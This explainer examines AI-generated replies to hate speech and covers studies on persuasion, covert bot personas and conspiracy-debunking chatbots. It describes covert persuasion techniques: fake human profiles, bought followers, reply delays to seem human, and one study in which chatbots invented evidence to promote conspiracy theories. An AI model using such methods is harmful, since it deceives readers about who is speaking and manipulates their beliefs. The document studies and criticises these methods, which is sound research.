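# AI-Written Replies to Hate Speech: Risks of Manipulating Opinion and Reinforcing Stereotypes

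## How language models answer hate speech, and the two harms at issue

Hate speech is expression that attacks or demeans people because of a group they belong to, such as a religion, an ethnicity or a gender. Counterspeech is a direct reply meant to undermine the hateful message without removing it. Volunteers and charities write these replies by hand, but they can now have a language model write them instead. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces new text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. Some of these systems post replies on their own, and others draft them for a person to edit and send.

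AI-written replies to hate speech can cause two harms. The operator, whoever runs the system, can use the replies to move readers toward an undisclosed agenda, which is an aim they don't know about and would want to know about. A reply can also repeat or strengthen a stereotype about the people it defends. A stereotype is a belief that members of a group share some trait, and it can be complimentary, as in "They're such hard workers."

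Plenty of hate speech is legal, and much of it is indirect. Implicit hate speech is more common online than explicit hate speech, according to *The Role of AI in Counterspeech*, a 2026 report by Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues for the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt). Implicit messages often suggest a stereotype, or general claim about a group, without stating it. Platforms have little legal duty to remove such posts, so the main remedy is to answer them.

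### Why people automate replies

Few people who see hate speech answer it. In a German study that Obermaier and colleagues cite, 25% of those who had seen it online had intervened. People stay silent because they assume someone else will speak up, fear becoming targets themselves, cannot think what to say, or lack the time to say it well.

People who reply regularly face a different problem, because no one can read everything on a large platform to find the posts most worth answering. Rieger and Haim (2026), in *Threat and Remedy*, describe the emotional and cognitive burden of doing this work for long. They add that the groups that hate speech targets most are often among those most likely to engage in counterspeech or benefit from it, and that AI-amplified hate can quickly overwhelm any one person's capacity to respond.

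Automated replies are older than today's language models. In 2010 Nigel Leck built a Twitter account, @AI_AGW, that found people who denied global warming and sent them explanations of the science, according to Engadget's *Sarah Nyberg's Twitter bot feeds the emptiness of alt-right trolls* (2016). A language model can also write a new reply to each post, tailored to the post's wording and in whatever voice the operator asks for.

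### A reply, step by step

An invented example shows where the two harms can arise. A local newspaper runs a story about flood defences, and a reader comments: "Don't expect the Lithuanians to help. They keep to themselves." The implied stereotype is that Lithuanian immigrants do not care about the town. A group called Good Neighbours runs a system that answers comments like this one. A housing company that wants planning permission for a new estate pays for the system.

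**Detecting the post.** The comment contains no slur, so a list of banned words would miss it. A classifier, a model trained on posts that people have labelled hateful or harmless, might catch it. When the labellers disagree, the majority usually decides, so hostility that mainly the targeted group would recognise can be labelled harmless, and the classifier then learns to miss it. Classifiers also flag some dialects too readily, which is a separate problem of unequal treatment. The agenda can influence the process even before detection, because Good Neighbours might monitor only threads about new building.

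**Deciding whether to answer.** If the system answers hostile remarks from opponents of the estate but ignores the same remarks from its supporters, each reply would be fair, but anyone reading the whole thread would think the opponents are bigots. Reviewing replies one at a time would not catch this. Some tools leave the choice of what to answer to a person. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) describes one in which the user starts every reply, with no automatic detection or prompts to intervene.

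Researchers have classified counterspeech strategies in many ways. *Echoes of Norms* (2026), a study of how counterspeech bots influence bystanders, lists several that early work on Twitter identified, including factual correction, pointing out contradictions, warning of consequences and humour. Obermaier and colleagues use five broader groups: empathy, reasons, reminders of norms, sanctions such as mockery or insult, and support for the target. They interpret the research as showing that the first three reduce hateful content and that sanctions work less well.

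A factual reply to the flood comment might be "Four of the eleven flood wardens are Lithuanian." An empathetic one might be "It's hard when a town changes fast, but these are your neighbours." A warning might be "Your employer can see this", and a joke might be "They kept to themselves so well that they filled my sandbags." However, the factual reply implies that the families must earn their welcome by volunteering, and the empathetic one implies agreement that their arrival is the problem. The warning applies pressure without giving an argument, and the joke repeats the original jibe.

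**Prompting the model.** *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026) includes a working prompt in full. The prompt begins "You are an NGO operator" and instructs the model to write a two-sentence reply to a hateful claim. It supplies writing guidelines and an article from a non-governmental organisation, and tells the model to draw only on that article and not to cite sources in brackets. Restricting the model to a vetted source is a sensible guard against invented facts. But people who read the reply never see the short prompt that set the persona (the identity the model adopts), the evidence and the aim. Good Neighbours could use the same prompt with the housing company's brochure in place of the NGO's article.

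The prompt can also include personal data. Tailoring means fitting a reply to the post, the conversation or known facts about the recipient. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports on models that use people's Reddit histories to personalise replies. Its ethics section warns of behavioural profiling and of others reusing the technique for "manipulative, deceptive, or politically targeted persuasion at scale".

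A model can also reproduce stereotypes from its training data without anyone intending it. Under the in-browser tool's guidelines, the model should not repeat slurs more than needed to identify the target, which deals with the crude cases. The guidelines would not stop a reply such as "Lithuanians are the hardest-working people in this town and never ask for anything," which stereotypes a group without using a slur.

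A model can write many replies to one post, so the operator needs a way to choose among them. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each of three pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine in 130 ways, combining 13 rhetorical techniques with 10 writing styles. Five political science students compared the 390 replies two at a time. They judged repetition in an emotional style the most persuasive, fear mongering in an empathic style the most emotionally stirring, and card stacking (presenting only the evidence that favours one side) in a metaphorical style the most likely to be shared.

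The same team then automated the selection. Eighteen simulated pro-Russian users scored new drafts from 0 to 100, and another part of the system rewrote the prompts in response, for up to 25 rounds. None of the three scores measures accuracy. On an automated check for harmful language, the finished replies did as well as expert-written counterspeech or better, but a polite reply that is one-sided and frightening would also pass such a check. Five students are a small panel, and wartime propaganda is very different from a remark about the neighbours, so the particular ranking may not carry over, but the incentive to favour high-scoring replies would. If Good Neighbours keeps whichever drafts collect the most likes, the line about the hardest-working people in town could easily be chosen over the one about the flood wardens, even if nobody at the housing company wanted that.

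A person may review the draft before it is posted. Obermaier and colleagues warn of "cognitive loafing", in which people accept a machine's suggestion with little thought. A reviewer looking for rudeness would let a flattering stereotype through, and might not know who is paying for the reply. With the co-writing tool, a person stays in charge of the reply but cannot control what the model generates first.

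The last element is the account that posts the reply. If its profile names the housing company, readers can discount what it posts. If the profile is "Rūta, mum of two, here since 2009" and there is no Rūta, the reply is falsely presented as coming from a witness. It may also contain a second stereotype, because a person or a model had to make it sound like a Lithuanian mother wrote it.

### Three audiences

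The reply about the flood wardens has at least three groups of readers, and it can help one group while failing another. The author of the comment may reconsider or hit back harder. The Lithuanian families may feel that someone has stood up for them, or, as Obermaier and colleagues point out, they may see only a shallow show of sympathy directed at the person who insulted them. Bystanders may join in, adopt the view in the reply, or scroll past.

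An operator with an agenda will care most about the bystanders, who came to read about flood defences and have no particular reason to be on guard. Kronfeld and colleagues tuned their replies against hostile simulated users, partly on the intuition that replies that scored well with those users would also work on less committed readers. So although a fall in the author's hateful posts would be welcome, it would not show how the replies affected everyone else, or how the families felt when they read them.

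### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, broadly, is changing someone's belief or attitude by any communication, fair or unfair. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often by hiding facts about the source, the aim or the evidence. Philosophers agree that it differs from giving someone good reasons and from forcing them, but they disagree about most other aspects of it. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), groups most accounts under three ideas.

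The first account is that manipulation bypasses reason. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a prominent version, defining online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. A false profile fits this definition well. The standard objection is that most people call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulative, even though the person being influenced can see them. Some philosophers reply that the influence can be open so long as the intention behind it is hidden. That helps with the housing company, but not with a teenager nagging for a phone, who hides neither the influence nor the intention.

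The other two ideas are trickery and pressure. On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, attention to the wrong thing, or an emotion that does not suit the situation. On the pressure account, manipulation attaches a penalty to refusing, though one too mild to count as force. Telling someone "Your employer can see this" applies pressure without trickery. Some philosophers accept both kinds, but they then cannot say what unites them.

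It is hard to say whether Good Neighbours is being manipulative when it posts the line about the flood wardens. The line is true, and the people who run the group like the Lithuanian families and are glad to defend them, but they do not mention the housing company.

There is a decent argument that the reply is not manipulation. A good reason is good no matter who gives it, a bystander can check how many wardens are Lithuanian, and nobody has applied any pressure. But the company chose which true facts to present and where, and Noggle observes that even accurate information may manipulate through its selection. Readers also use a speaker's identity as evidence, and they trust a neighbour because a neighbour has nothing to sell. The fairest verdict is probably split. The reply is honest persuasion in what it says about the comment on Lithuanians. Insofar as it also warms readers toward the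 estate, it works partly because they do not know the estate is involved, and that part is manipulation on the hidden-influence view. The false "Rūta" profile would remove most of the doubt, because it gives readers a false belief about who is speaking.

Good intentions alone do not make manipulation acceptable. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. A common view is that it is presumptively wrong, though special circumstances can cancel that presumption and a good enough end can outweigh it. Shlomo Cohen, whom Noggle discusses, rejects the presumption and thinks manipulation is not typically bad, because it helps so much of social life run smoothly.

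It is also unclear whether a system without intentions can manipulate anyone. Noggle imagines an algorithm that tries out different content and keeps whatever produces more of some target behaviour. It could settle on tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One proposal, drawing on Michael Klenk's work, counts influence as manipulative when whoever exerts it does not care whether it shows people real reasons. Another faults the designer for taking too little care. Either proposal would cover an operator who ranks drafts by how widely people will share them and never checks why the top drafts ranked highest.

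Since the definitions conflict, it is more useful to ask the same plain questions of every case:

- Does the reader know that a machine wrote the reply?
- Does the reader know who is behind it and what it is for?
- Are its claims true?
- Does it use personal data?
- What does it say or imply about a group?

The first question is harder to answer when a person has edited a machine's draft. Obermaier and colleagues leave open how much a machine must contribute before a reply should be labeled.

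### A bot that argues with harassers

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher known for helping to stop the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, has built a system that uses a language model to reply to online harassers. According to Tech Times UK's *WannaCry Hero Builds AI Bot to Trap Internet Trolls in Endless Arguments* (2026), Hutchins looks through the account history of anyone who leaves a nasty comment under his posts and adds them to a watchlist if they seem to be a serial harasser. His program then passes their subsequent replies to a locally run model, which answers automatically. The prompt tells the model that it is "a calm, confident human being" and that its job is to be "as annoying as possible while still keeping them engaged".

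The bot is a borderline case of counterspeech because its purpose is to occupy the author, not to undermine what the author wrote. Hutchins reasons that a blocked troll will find someone more easily hurt. He ran the system for three days. One user reportedly spent about 20 minutes a day arguing with it before Hutchins revealed what it was, after which the account went private. Another argued with the bot under the post in which Hutchins had explained it. These anecdotes cannot show whether anyone else received less abuse as a result.

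The people arguing did not know that a machine was answering or that its aim was to use up their time. One man decided who got this treatment by judging their account histories. The published part of the prompt contains nothing about social groups and no instruction to be accurate. Hutchins also explains the method by pointing to a weakness in its targets, saying that trolls are "usually deeply insecure" and that calm annoys them. This comes very close to Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation. The method could still be justified if a good enough end outweighs the presumption against manipulation. That justification is weaker for bystanders who mistake the bot for a person, since they have harassed nobody.

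### The risks at scale

Hutchins's watchlist is short, and the bidt report focuses more on what happens when many operators run such systems at once. The report came out of an early 2025 workshop for researchers and practitioners from counterspeech organisations and the tech industry, so it presents what experts agreed on rather than new experimental results.

Some of the risks the report describes come from the models: biased training data, confident false statements, and a tendency to favour persuasiveness over accuracy. Others depend on how people react. Readers may find machine-written replies cold or patronising and hold their views more firmly. Large numbers of automated replies could drown out real conversation, which the report calls "censorship by noise". People who write their own replies could also be mistaken for bots. Obermaier and colleagues cite research in which people familiar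 with X, formerly Twitter, were more likely to take an account for a bot when they disagreed with it, and counterspeech is by nature addressed first to someone who disagrees with it. Authoritarian governments could also misuse detection tools to target dissidents, and harassers could mass-produce abuse aimed at anyone who speaks up.

The report suggests that machines help with logical or calming replies and with patiently pointing out contradictions, while people supply empathy and solidarity with targets. That seems sensible, but there is not much evidence for it yet. Obermaier and colleagues say that researchers have mostly judged for themselves whether automated counterspeech is effective, and that only a handful of studies have tested how users respond to it.

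## A field experiment on X that answered hateful posts with AI replies

In June and July 2024, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, three researchers in Munich, replied publicly to more than 2,000 people who had just posted something hateful on X, then tracked what those people posted over the next two weeks. A language model wrote about half of the replies. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (2024), they describe this as the first test, to their knowledge, of whether tailored AI replies reduce hate speech on a real platform. It was a field experiment, in which they randomly assigned treatments to people in their ordinary setting. They also preregistered the study by filing their planned analysis in advance. The Munich Center for Machine Learning still lists the paper as a preprint, so the 2024 figures are the current ones.

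### How the experiment worked

The team searched X for slurs, names of religious and ethnic groups, and words such as "terror" and "parasite". They read the results themselves and kept the posts they judged hateful. They skipped verified organisations, likely bots and people who rarely posted, which left 2,778 people. They later dropped 99 who had changed their privacy settings or whom X had suspended, and 15 who opted out, leaving 2,664 for the analysis.

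The team randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. The control group got no reply. Two groups got a generic reply from a small stock of prewritten messages, and two got a reply that Meta's Llama 3 model wrote for that particular post. In each pair, one group's replies asked for empathy with the people under attack, and the other's warned the poster about consequences such as damaged job prospects.

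The prompt described Llama as "a social media user committed to countering hate speech". The model had to work out why the post was harmful, then consider either how the targets would feel or what the poster stood to lose. Its reply could be two or three short sentences long and had to avoid confrontational language. Some replies were sensible, such as one to a complaint that Muslims hate Christians, which acknowledged the person's frustration and asked them not to generalise about a whole community. Others were odd. One told someone who had called the investor Bill Ackman a parasite that such language could bring "potential legal repercussions", which is almost certainly an empty threat. Another rebuked someone for calling Joe Biden a Nazi, an insult that does not attack anyone for belonging to a group.

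After two weeks, the team checked whether each person had deleted their original post. They also collected up to 100 of each person's posts from those two weeks and used a classifier to count the hateful ones. Finally, they compared the average toxicity of each person's posts before and after the reply, using Google's Perspective, which scores text from 0 to 1.

### What the replies changed

| Group | Deleted the original post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks (average) | Change in toxicity |
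|---|---|---|---|
| No reply (control) | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| AI empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| AI warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

The generic warning had the best result in the table. People who received it went on to write an average of 8.04 hateful posts in a fortnight, about 11% fewer than the control group's 9.07.

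These are raw averages, and some of the gaps between them will be due to chance. Bär and colleagues therefore ran regressions that adjust for differences between people, such as how many followers they had and how hateful their posts already were. Each regression gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the reply had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

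Two results were significant compared with the control group. The generic warning reduced later hateful posts by 1.03 (p = 0.022), though the true effect could plausibly range from almost nothing to nearly two posts. The AI empathy reply made people 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete what they had written (p = 0.0345). The generic empathy reply had nearly the same effect on deletion, at 2.62 points, but just missed the threshold for significance (p = 0.055), although the paper's discussion counts it as significant. None of the replies significantly affected toxicity.

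Two more results were significant only when the team compared AI replies with generic ones. People who got an AI warning made 0.84 more hateful posts than people who got a generic warning (p = 0.032). Toxicity rose by 2.80 percentage points more after an empathetic AI reply than after a generic empathetic one (p = 0.048). The raw toxicity gap in the table is 6.75 points, but more than half of it disappears when the regression adjusts for differences between the people in each group.

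### How far "backfire" is justified

"Backfire" literally means that an AI reply did more harm than silence. Only the deletion result supports that claim, and it rests on small numbers. If the five groups were about equal in size, with some 530 people each, roughly 38 people in the control group deleted their posts, compared with roughly 20 in the AI empathy group. The generic empathy replies, which people wrote, did almost as badly, so the problem may be the appeal to empathy and have little to do with AI.

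The other unfavourable results don't show that AI replies were worse than no reply. People who got an AI warning posted more hate than people who got a generic warning, but after adjustment they posted slightly less than people who got no reply. The team could not distinguish the 9.74% rise in toxicity from the control group's 3.44%. The evidence supports only the claim that the AI replies did not help and a generic warning may have helped a little.

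Even that claim is weakly supported, because the team ran many tests and the paper reports no correction for their number. There were 12 comparisons with the control group (four kinds of reply on three outcomes) and six between AI and generic replies. If no reply had any effect, about one of those 18 tests would be significant by chance. Four were significant, which is more than expected, but none would stay below 0.05 under even a lenient correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg method applied separately to the three outcomes in each comparison. The generic warning's p-value, for example, would rise from 0.022 to 0.066.

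The finding about AI warnings is also fragile because its p-value rose to 0.107 when the team accounted for possible differences in how paying X subscribers and other users react. Subscribers seemed to react worse than other users to empathetic AI replies, posting more hateful content after them (p = 0.012). The team's other checks, such as pooling both AI groups, agreed with the main results.

Bär and colleagues suggest that AI replies may have done worse than stock messages because recipients recognised the text as machine-written and felt deceived. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure this or ask the recipients on X whether they thought they were talking to a machine. They surveyed 500 other people to see whether a model could write a convincing warning, and found that these people recognised AI and human warnings equally well.

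The experiment also cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that people dislike a detailed telling-off from a stranger, whoever writes it. The AI replies differed from the generic warnings in two ways. A model wrote them, and they explained exactly what was wrong with the particular post rather than addressing hateful posts in general. At least one repeated an antisemitic slur in order to object to it. No group received a tailored reply from a person or a generic one from a model, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

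Llama 3 is also an old model. The team saw no qualitative difference in the replies when they tried GPT-4, but the models of late 2026 are much more capable. Repeating the experiment could produce better results because the replies are better, or because fewer people suspect that a machine wrote them. It would be worrying if the improvement came from fewer people suspecting a machine.

### Earlier experiments found nearly the opposite

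Three years earlier, empathy had looked like the best strategy. *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment, done without language models, on 1,350 people who had posted racist or xenophobic messages on Twitter. Some got an appeal to empathy, some a warning that friends and family could see the post, and some a funny picture of an animal asking them to stop tweeting, while the rest got nothing.

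Over the next four weeks, people in the empathy group posted an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets than the control group. They were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet. Warnings and humour had no significant effect. *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, from the researchers' own Immigration Policy Lab, calls the results "clear" and puts the drop in hateful posts at around one-third. The paper is more cautious. After Hangartner and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.112 for the drop in xenophobic tweets and 0.053 for deletion, though a joint test across four outcomes did favour empathy (p = 0.017).

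In 2021, empathy increased deletions and warnings had no effect. In 2024, empathy seemed to reduce deletions, and only a generic warning helped. Bär and colleagues think the platform may have changed, with hateful users now facing fewer repercussions. *X under Musk's leadership*, a 2025 study, found substantial hate on the platform after Elon Musk took over, but that doesn't show that replies have become less effective. Bär and colleagues doubt that their sample was too small to detect a benefit, because it was larger than in earlier studies. However, they split it five ways, so each comparison was only somewhat more precise than in 2021.

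The wording may matter too. One of the 2021 messages, "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this," sounds as if the writer had particular people in mind. One of the generic empathy replies from 2024 ends "Let's commit to kindness and build connections, not divisions," which sounds more like a slogan.

A follow-up to the 2021 study gives the firmest evidence that a reply can lead someone to delete a post. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, ran an experiment with 2,102 Twitter users in the winter of 2021–22, before Musk bought the company. Some messages asked the author to imagine reading the tweet as a member of the group it attacked, some to remember being attacked online themselves, and some described how such tweets hurt a friend. Among people who got one of these, 8.7%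 deleted the tweet, against 5.1% of the control group, and the difference remained significant after correction (p = 0.012). Their later xenophobic posting did not fall significantly. A fourth kind of message simply expressed disapproval. Of the 418 responses to all four kinds, 13 were apologetic and 180 doubled down or attacked the account that had replied.

Gennaro and colleagues also looked at bystanders, which the other experiments here did not. Xenophobic tweets received about two likes on average in the control group and about 0.9 after a message about the targets' perspective (p = 0.080 after correction). The researchers counted a deleted tweet as having no likes, so part of the drop comes from users deleting their tweets and isn't evidence that the reply made bystanders less willing to endorse them.

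*Artificial intelligence against hate* (Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues, 2021) is the closest early forerunner of the Munich experiment, and it used an actual bot. For around six months, the bot answered personal attacks, a broader category than hate speech, in two Reddit communities, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk. It assembled its replies from prepared phrases, such as "i hear you, bro" followed by a request for kinder words. Among users who got a message of disapproval, attacks fell from 2.3% of their comments in the 60 days before to 1.7% in the 60 days after. Attacks also fell among users who got reminders about respectful discussion or appeals to empathy, while the comparison group barely changed, from 1.9% to 2.0%.

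This result is weaker than it looks because Bilewicz and colleagues did not assign people at random. They took 437 comparison users from other parts of Reddit and picked a random moment for each, whereas the 454 treated users entered the study when the bot detected them attacking someone. People often calm down after an outburst whether or not anyone replies, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway. The study also kept only users who commented at least as much after the intervention as before it, which excluded anyone who commented less or left. Four of the seven authors worked at Samurai Labs, the company whose software detected the attacks.

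Other researchers have studied replies that people posted of their own accord. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) examines whether new members of online hate communities stop posting in them after someone answers them. According to USC Viterbi's *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (2024), polite replies made little or no difference, while hostile ones made newcomers about 10% more likely to leave. The article still advises against hostility because it leads to more hostility and may push people into more extreme forums where nobody argues with them. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* examined more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter and found the least hate after people stated a plain opinion without insults, even if the opinion was not factual. In both studies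 people chose whom to answer, which makes cause and effect harder to separate than in an experiment.

One reply from a stranger usually seems to have little effect on the person who gets it. That weakens the case for automated counterspeech, but it should also reduce fears that a single AI reply could turn its recipient toward a hidden agenda. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots that hold long conversations with people, and almost no evidence about bystanders who see hundreds of replies.

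### Accounts that looked like ordinary users

The accounts in the Munich experiment had unisex English names and revealed no gender, ethnicity, nationality or beliefs. Bär and colleagues created them at least three months in advance. To make them look natural, the team posted remarks about things like a sunset and reposted NASA and ESPN. People controlled the accounts and checked the tone of every reply, but did not tell recipients that a model had written it or that they were in a study. After the experiment, the team explained it to the participants and let them withdraw their data.

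The case for running the experiment without telling the recipients is fairly strong. People behave differently when they know researchers are watching, and they often say in surveys that they would be civil and then are not. The replies were short, public and much milder than what people on X usually say to each other. The recipients had just posted abuse, and an ethics board at LMU Munich approved the plan. The personas also had almost no detail, and none claimed an experience that would give its words extra weight. By contrast, 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the bots in the covert experiment on r/changemyview at times posed as a rape victim or a Black man.

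The defence is weakest on consent. The paper argues that users agree to receive public replies when they accept X's terms of service. They do, but that is different from agreeing to let researchers experiment on them, collect their posts and score those posts for hatefulness. Participants could withdraw after the experiment was explained to them, but only 15 did, which may mean that few objected or that few read the message. Bystanders who saw the replies and people attacked in the original posts were not given that choice. If empathy replies really did lead users to leave their posts up, the people attacked in them were harmed as a result.

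William Wang, a computer scientist who worked on an early system for generating replies to hate speech, opposed this kind of concealment well before the experiment. He said that bots "will need to declare their identities to humans at the beginning", according to Axios' *Fighting hate with AI-powered retorts* (2019). The Munich team did not include a group whose replies disclosed that AI wrote them, so they could not show whether disclosure would have made the replies less effective.

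Researchers in this field commonly disguised their accounts before language models arrived. Gennaro and colleagues bought about 900 followers for each of their accounts. Bilewicz and colleagues bought a Reddit account with an established history, gave their bot a male username to suit r/MensRights, and delayed its replies by three to six minutes to make it seem human. An experimenter filled out its profile with comments about octopuses and jazz albums. These methods are easier to excuse when researchers stop after the study, report what they did and serve no sponsor's hidden interest, but a company or government could use the same methods without disclosing them.

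### Tailoring replies to the author's history

A reply tailored to a post may also need to be tailored to the person to do better than a stock message. Lorenzo Cima and colleagues tested this in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, published in July 2026. They took 128 toxic comments from five Reddit communities about American politics and had versions of Llama 2 answer each one in 36 ways.

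Some versions of the model received only the toxic comment. Others also received the preceding messages in the conversation, ten of the commenter's earlier comments, or a summary of the commenter's writing style, vocabulary and interests that the model had written from twenty earlier comments. The team also fine-tuned some versions on collections of counterspeech or on ordinary arguments from the same communities.

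Cima and colleagues first scored all 4,608 replies automatically. These scores can be misleading. For instance, they measured relevance by counting the words a reply shared with the toxic comment, so a reply that repeated the insult would score well. No single technique improved every score. Training the model on the communities' own conversations made its replies more varied and, by this measure, more relevant, but also more toxic, presumably because the model learned to sound like people arguing about politics on Reddit.

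The team then asked crowdworkers to rate typical replies from the untailored baseline and six tailored versions, including the best and worst scorers of each type. The crowdworkers judged how likely a reply was to bring the author back to a civil conversation and how artificial it seemed. They rated replies as more persuasive and more suitable when simple prompts combined the conversation with the author's earlier comments. Several other kinds of tailoring made the replies seem worse.

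This only appears to contradict the Munich result, because the two teams use "generic" differently. Bär and colleagues use it for a stock message that ignores the post, while Cima and colleagues use it for a reply that a model writes from the post alone, which the Munich team called tailored. The newer study therefore starts from what the Munich team called tailored replies, and it never compares its best replies with the plain warning that did best on X.

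The crowdworkers were also guessing about someone else, since they had not written the toxic comments and nobody was correcting them in public. Someone who finds a reply persuasive on a rating form might be furious to receive it, especially on learning that a machine had used ten of their old comments to write it. Llama 2 was already old when the study came out, and a newer model might make better use of a person's history. The study collected opinions about the replies but did not send them to the people they answered, so it is still unknown whether a better reply would make those people any less hateful.

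## Chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy beliefs, and into them

A single AI reply had little effect on strangers on X. Chatbots have been much more effective with people who agree to talk to them for several minutes, even about conspiracy theories that target Jews. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, describes a January 2025 experiment with 1,224 American adults who each believed at least one such theory. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study and published it on its website.

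### Debunking antisemitic conspiracy theories

The team asked people to rate six antisemitic claims from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). One was that powerful Jewish families such as the Rothschilds manipulate world events, and another was that the evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated. About half of the 2,432 people who passed an attention check rated at least one claim above 50. Those who did then explained in their own words what they believed and why, and a language model condensed each explanation into one statement for them to rate.

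Rabb and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which had instructions to argue against the theory and to "mostly focus on the facts" instead of scolding. A control group talked to the same model about working from home. The third group also talked about working from home, then read that an AI had classed their belief as a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

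The debunking conversation lowered people's confidence in their theory by 13.1 points more than the control conversation did, a drop of 16%, and by 9.3 points more than the bare warning did. Participants sometimes report a change of mind to please the researchers. People who read the warning could tell what the researchers wanted, yet their confidence fell only about 4 points more than the control group's. The wish to please therefore probably explains little of the drop, although people may feel more pressure to concede after a whole argument than after reading one message.

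Average confidence in the debunking group fell from 82 to 67, so people typically still thought their theory was more likely true than false. When 896 of the participants came back about a month later, the debunking group's average had risen only slightly, to 70. But the control group's confidence had fallen by then too, so the team estimates that about half of the original effect remained.

The conversations had less effect on attitudes to Jews in general. Across all participants, favourability toward Jews rose by only about 1 point more than in the control group, which could easily be chance. Among the 266 people who had started with an unfavourable view, it rose by 7.3 points, or 25%. The researchers had planned in advance to check whether the effect depended on people's initial views, so they did not pick this subgroup because it had improved. A month later, however, a direct comparison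 of the groups found no significant difference in these people's attitudes. The debunking also weakened conspiracy beliefs somewhat less among the most antisemitic participants, the people a counterspeaker would most like to reach.

ADL's press release *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025) calls the study's authors "independent researchers supported by ADL". It reports the 25% improvement but not the flat result for participants as a whole. There is no sign that ADL influenced the findings, and the team had preregistered its main predictions. ADL does have plans for the method, however, and in the release Matt Williams, one of its vice presidents, talks about integrating such tools into search engines and social media.

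That would make ADL close to an operator, and it would have to decide how prominently to put its name on the chatbot. Someone who thinks that Jewish organisations secretly control the media is unlikely to trust a chatbot from one. Rabb and colleagues worry that believers will see the chatbot as part of the conspiracy, and suggest being open about its goals and its prompt. But even an operator with good aims could be tempted to hide the sponsor.

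### Where the method came from and why it works

The method comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which tested it on 2,190 believers in various conspiracy theories. Most of these theories, such as those about the Kennedy assassination or aliens, have nothing to do with hatred of a group. Participants described a theory they believed, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. They knew they were talking to an AI.

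Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Their belief had not significantly rebounded two months later. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, and larger among people who already trusted AI.

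Costello and colleagues thought earlier attempts at debunking had failed because they did not address each believer's particular reasons. In the ADL data, those reasons varied widely. Of the claims participants made in support of the Great Replacement, the theory that Jews are scheming to replace white Christians, 60% came from just one person each, so a stock rebuttal would miss most of them.

In *Just the Facts*, a follow-up with 2,193 participants, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. They also had the model halve the length of its answers, or inform people without trying to persuade them. None of these changes made much difference. The effect shrank substantially only when they told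 the model to persuade without evidence or arguments.

The method also seems to work less well when there are fewer facts to use. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested it within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points more than in the control groups, roughly half the effect found with older theories. In the Trump conversations, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model used less evidence and more often urged caution and asked questions.

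This is encouraging for anyone who believes facts can change minds. But the people in these conversations mostly took the chatbot's claims on trust, and a chatbot can also make false claims.

### The same method in reverse

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans on what happens when a chatbot argues for a conspiracy theory. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75 so that it could rise or fall. The researchers then randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. The prompts allowed the chatbot to invent evidence, except where the researchers were testing an instruction to be truthful.

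One participant thought there might be something to the idea that the government controls people's behaviour with chemtrails, the chemicals that some people believe aircraft spray. After GPT-4o had argued for it with made-up evidence, the participant's confidence rose from 49 to 99. Most people moved much less, as these averages show:

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | Share of false claims when arguing for it |
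|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
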